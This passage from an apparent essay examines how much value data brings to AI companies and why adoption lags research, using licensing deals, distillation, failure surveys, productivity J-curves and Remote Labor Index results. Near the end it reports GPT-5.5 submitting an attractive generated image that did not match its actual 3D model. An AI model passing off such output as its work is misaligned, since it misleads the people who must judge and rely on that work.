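Licences for existing text are often not exclusive. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, and a few months later Reddit also made a deal with OpenAI. Both buyers got useful text, but it gave neither an advantage over the other.

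Anthropic's payment for books was much larger. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a court gave final approval in July 2026 to a $1.5 billion settlement over books the company had taken from pirate libraries. That comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, but it is not a market price for training data, because Anthropic was paying to avoid a trial. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company deliberately copies without permission. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. If other courts agree, a laboratory can use the same book for little more than its retail price.

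Data could contribute a lot even if companies spent little on it. Better text may account for most of the gains in small pretraining experiments, but a seller of text can charge only what the buyer would lose by buying from someone else. If five suppliers offer equally good training tasks, competition will keep the price near the cost of making them, however much the tasks improve the model.

### Copying and inventing data

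Ng argued in 2016 that data protects a business, assuming that competitors could not easily get similar data. Competitors can now get some of it more cheaply.

Inventors of algorithms can generate data themselves, as TabPFN's inventors did instead of collecting tables from banks or hospitals. Reinforcement learning environments also produce data, because a laboratory can save a model's successful attempts and train other models to imitate them. Barber and Denain found that laboratories behind the leaders were especially interested in this kind of training, since it is simpler than running reinforcement learning on a large scale. But artificial data is a greater threat to companies whose data teaches general skills than to companies whose data records facts about their own customers, such as which products they returned.

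A company can also benefit from a competitor's data by distilling the competitor's model. Suppose North spends $1 million collecting return records and uses them to build a shopping assistant that anyone can query for a cent per question. South asks it 100,000 questions, which costs $1,000, and trains its own assistant on the replies without ever seeing the return records. If the copy provides 80% of the benefit, North's advantage falls from $2 per order to 40 cents, and its annual profit falls from $200,000 to $40,000.

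Search companies did something similar before language models. Cliqz's browser software recorded which Google results its users clicked on, so Cliqz could learn from Google's rankings. Klein and colleagues also describe an experiment at a small Chinese search engine that used the market leader's search suggestions to produce its own. When the researchers cut off this source for some users, the click rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%.

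The Chinese example also shows the weakness of relying on a competitor, which can withdraw access at any time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products, and both companies can block accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk. However, a provider cannot block everyone, because its business is selling those answers.

Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, threatens inventors as much as data owners. A strong model's answers reflect its training data, its algorithms and the computation that went into it, so a rival that trains on them gets some of the benefit of all three. A laboratory can therefore lose part of its lead even if it keeps a new training method secret.

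### Secret algorithms and ageing data

Ng's argument also assumed that leading teams would publish their algorithms, but many have stopped doing so. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's architecture, training method or dataset. Like the owner of private data, an inventor who keeps a method secret can profit from it as long as nobody else finds it.

How much the data and the algorithm each earn depends on how long their advantage lasts. North's return records bring in $200,000 a year at first, or about $16,700 a month. If they lose 3% of their value every month, as Abis and Veldkamp assumed for financial data, and North adds nothing to them, they will earn about $556,000 in total. North's secret algorithm can earn more than that, up to $750,000, if South needs 18 months to rediscover it, but only up to $250,000 if South needs six.

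The large AI laboratories are beginning to show that a company can keep some of the value it creates, but their results do not show which input is responsible. Anthropic's 2025 expenses exceeded its revenue by about $5.2 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its private data, secret methods, access to computation and established customers could all have contributed, and a competitor would need some of each to match it. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computation, so its suppliers will receive a large part of whatever it earns.

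Companies with many customers can replace ageing data more easily than newcomers can. A collection that loses 3% of its value each month is worth half as much after about 23 months, so a company that bought its data once has to buy again. North, by contrast, gets new return records whenever a customer sends back a pan.

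## How much of the delay between research and use does data explain?

In the example of the two kitchenware shops, South adopted North's published algorithm straight away, but real companies often take years to use a published method. Sometimes this is because their data was not fit for the purpose, the explanation favored by people who think most of the value comes from data engineering. There are at least four other explanations, and in the best-known complaint about the delay, much of the blame falls on researchers.

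### Research that stops at the benchmark

In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Wagstaff argued that researchers were improving scores on standard datasets without asking whether anyone outside their field benefited. She reviewed 152 papers from ICML 2011, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 148 with experiments, 34 used only artificial data or datasets from the UCI archive, a public collection of standard test problems. Only one explained what its results meant for the field its data came from.

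Researchers had competed for years to classify the archive's irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Nobody could tell from their accuracy scores alone whether a classifier was good enough to use. Wagstaff pointed out that 80% might be enough for naming irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat may want 99% or more.

Wagstaff traced the problem to what researchers could publish. A useful project begins with choosing a problem, collecting data and designing features, and ends with interpreting the results and persuading people to adopt the system. Reviewers mostly rewarded the steps in between, especially developing new algorithms. Data work was therefore only one of several necessary jobs that did little for a researcher's career.

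One project that Wagstaff praised still needed much more work after its first good result. Working with doctors, its researchers built a system that could have detected half of all cases of fetal hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can injure a baby's brain, early enough to intervene. Its false positive rate was 7.5%. If 20 of every 10,000 babies had the condition, the system would catch ten of them and raise about 750 false alarms. Whether a hospital should use it depends on what the staff do when an alarm sounds, and the researchers were still working towards clinical trials.

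Publishing has changed somewhat since 2012. In 2021, NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers can publish data work without inventing an algorithm. Companies such as Booking.com and Airbnb have published results from live products. But *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) still describes benchmarking as a mainly technical process that can become detached from users and from effects on people.

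### Five possible causes

To blame a delay on data, one has to rule out the other causes. Each would leave different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Missing or unusable data | The same model succeeds once somebody supplies or repairs the data |
| Integration with existing systems | The model succeeds when an employee pastes in the information, but the company's software cannot deliver it |
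| Reorganised work | The tool works and has the data it needs, but results improve only after jobs or procedures change |
| Regulation and liability | Similar companies adopt the tool sooner where the rules are looser, or soon after the rules change |
| Models that were not good enough | A newer model succeeds with the same data, software and procedures |

The first category covers several problems. Lawrence grades data by how ready it is. Grade C data is said to exist, but nobody has loaded it into a usable system, sometimes because of legal or ownership issues. Grade B data is available but still needs checking for faults such as missing values and duplicates. Grade A data is suitable for answering a particular question. Many researchers work only with grade A data, because they use benchmarks or collected the data for a specific purpose, so their papers rarely show how long a company takes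 to get its data to that grade.

Delays also overlap, so the time spent on data can be a poor guide to how much delay data causes. Suppose the kitchenware shop wants an assistant that can approve refunds. Engineers need six months to clean its records and then four months to connect the assistant to the order system. Meanwhile, lawyers take nine months to approve automatic refunds. The shop launches the assistant after ten months. If the records had been perfect from the start, the shop would still have had to wait nine months for the lawyers, so it would have launched only one month earlier.

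### What people say about failed projects

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), the research institute RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, 50 from industry and 15 from universities. It counted a project as a failure if the organisation saw it as one, for technical or business reasons. Among the industry interviewees, 84% named leadership failures as the main cause, such as choosing the wrong problem or changing priorities before a project could finish. Data came second, with 30 of the 50 describing persistent problems with its quality. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* also mentions an infrastructure failure, in which teams could not move models from a test environment into production. The university interviewees raised prestige and publication incentives, much as Wagstaff had.

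RAND counts it as a leadership failure when leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring, cleaning and exploring their organisation's data, but an engineer could equally call this a data problem. Most of RAND's interviewees were engineers without management roles, and Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that this may have led them to blame executives too much.

RAND's interviews help explain how projects go wrong, but they cannot show how often each cause is decisive. That would require a comparison with successful projects, which may also have had messy data. The interviews also cannot provide a failure rate. TechSpot led its coverage with the claim that 80% of AI projects fail, but RAND took that figure from earlier estimates.

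An even more famous figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. Headlines announced that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing, and *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) describes a sharp fall in technology shares that week. The researchers had reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

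The report's own breakdown supports a milder conclusion:

| Share of organisations | Investigated | Ran a pilot | Put into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General chat tools** | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| **Tools for a specific task** | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes the four-fifths of organisations that never ran a pilot of a task-specific tool. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. The report also said that just 5% of integrated pilots were producing millions of dollars in value, which encouraged the misreading that 95% of pilots failed. Its standard for success was demanding and subjective. Users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a pilot that saved each employee ten minutes a day might not have qualified.

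The report attributed the failures mainly to tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. A tool could fall short in these ways because the model lacked an ability, because nobody had connected it to the company's records, or because the records were useless, so the explanation fits three of the five causes. NANDA also designs protocols for AI agents, as Kahn notes, so it had an interest in concluding that companies needed more adaptable tools.

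In larger surveys, businesses cite other obstacles more often than data. When the UK's Office for National Statistics asked businesses in 2023 what kept them from adopting AI, the most common answers were difficulty identifying a use for it (39%), cost (21%) and a lack of expertise (16%). These answers predate today's agents, and they understate obstacles that companies meet late. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies see no use for AI and another 20 find it too expensive. Of the remaining 40, 30 start a project and discover that their data is unusable. In a survey, 40% of the companies would cite the lack of a use and only 30% would cite data, although bad data stopped three-quarters of the companies that saw a use for AI and could afford it.

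### Investment that looks like a loss

Even a company that solves these problems may appear less productive at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. To benefit from a broadly useful technology such as computers or AI, companies have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and organise their data. This work has lasting value, but official statistics mostly don't count it as investment.

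Suppose the kitchenware shop has ten employees, each producing $100,000 a year. In the first year of its AI project, two of them stop serving customers to clean records and rewrite procedures. In the second year they return to their old jobs, and everyone is 15% more productive:

| | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | $1,000,000 | None | $100,000 |
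| First year | $800,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Second year | $1,150,000 | None | $115,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 20% and then rises by 44%. But if the new records and procedures are counted, the employees produced as much in the first year as before, and the later improvement was 15%. On a graph, the recorded figures dip and then rise above their starting point, roughly like a letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017.

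An early dip in productivity is weak evidence that gains are on the way, because a company that spends $200,000 on a useless system also has one, and the two cases look different only later. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, followed American manufacturers and found that AI reduced productivity in the short run, but that earlier adopters that survived grew faster over time. The losses were concentrated among older businesses. That fits Lawrence's distinction between "greenfield" innovation, which starts afresh, and "brownfield" innovation, which has to work around existing infrastructure.

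The J-curve explains why gains from data work may arrive late, but not how much of the delay comes from data, because cleaning records, retraining employees and rewriting procedures all count as the same kind of unrecorded investment.

### A billion users without a data project

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption. New methods make models more capable, applications turn those capabilities into products, and adoption happens when people and organisations use the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and production around electric motors.

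Bad data doesn't always slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly gave away the answer. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, and hospitals adopted it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in a later independent study. Better data work would probably have delayed its introduction, and the delay would have been justified.

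General chat models are the clearest case of a technology that people adopted quickly without doing data work themselves. More than a billion people use AI, and someone who wants help with a letter doesn't have to collect examples or design features. The model's developer has already prepared the training data, and the user types in whatever else the model needs. Chat models also removed an obstacle that concerned Wagstaff, who repeated a saying that machine learning came "packaged in a Ph.D." because only experts could apply and maintain it.

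Many people can use a technology without using it for much of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI. The responses implied that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are old, but the distinction still matters. An employee can ask a chat model to improve an email without the company changing anything, but letting the model approve refunds requires order records, permission to spend money and a procedure for mistakes.

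### When the files stay the same and the models improve

The Remote Labor Index provides the best evidence that the limits of the models themselves delayed some uses. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

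In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (6 projects). By November 2026 the figure was 41.3% (about 99 projects), which Claude Fable 5.2 achieved at a high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The increase didn't depend on better input files.

The test setup changed along with the models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how, during 2026, the testers gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it was satisfactory or the money ran out. It is fairer to compare two Anthropic models that were both tested with this setup. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of projects and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but it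 also cost more to run, and the testers had set both limits so that agents would seldom reach them. Most of the difference therefore probably came from the model.

A simple calculation shows why a company might sensibly have waited for these improvements. Suppose an employee needs *c* hours to check the agent's work and *h* hours to do the project from scratch if the work is unacceptable. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the employee spends on average

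*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

hours per project. Using the agent saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. With one hour of checking and 11.5 hours of work, the agent has to succeed more than 8.7% of the time:

| Agent | Success rate | Employee's hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.5 |
| Best in October 2025 | 2.5% | 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 11.5 |
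| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 10.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 7.8 |

The first agents would have wasted the employee's time, however well the company had organised its data. The latest agents would save about a third of that time, not counting the cost of running them. A company that rejected agents in 2025 and adopted them in late 2026 may simply have been waiting for a good enough model.

Data may still have been important to the delay as a whole. A freelance project on the index comes with a brief and the files needed to complete it, so somebody has already found the information and obtained permission to share it. In Lawrence's terms, the agents started with something close to grade A data. The index therefore measures what a model can do after a company has dealt with many of the problems that data engineers complain about.

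Epoch AI's tests on its own work include more of those problems, because agents have to gather context as well as use tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on such tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Better models could close some of the remaining gap, but these tests would have to be repeated with all the context supplied to distinguish poor judgement from missing context.

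### Delays that better models leave behind

Agents that build pipelines can shorten the delays caused by data work and integration, but they cannot give a company the right to use grade C data that belongs to somebody else.

Checking also remains a bottleneck. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, which it had calibrated on older models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work that passed the automated check was unacceptable to people. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. A judge had to inspect the 3D model to notice the mismatch. If a company cannot automate such checks, it can use agents only as fast as its employees can review their work.

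Some delays come from how people work together. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* quotes Arvind Karunakaran, who studies organisations at Stanford, on companies that hire AI developers to look for inefficiencies and build tools for other departments. He thinks many of these projects go wrong in the first conversations between the developers and the employees whose work they want to change. A more capable model might build the tool in a day, but the employees would still have to explain what they need and agree to use it.

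Regulation can delay the use of a model that already works. 新智元 reports that US export controls interrupted the first evaluation of Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, so it covered only 218 of the 240 projects. The project files were ready and the model could do some of the work, so neither data nor capability explains that delay.

Other data, such as the repayment records of the British bank in Hand's study, takes time to come into existence. A better model might need fewer past loans to make a good prediction, and an agent could prepare the records in minutes, but the bank would still have to wait to find out whether this month's loans are repaid.
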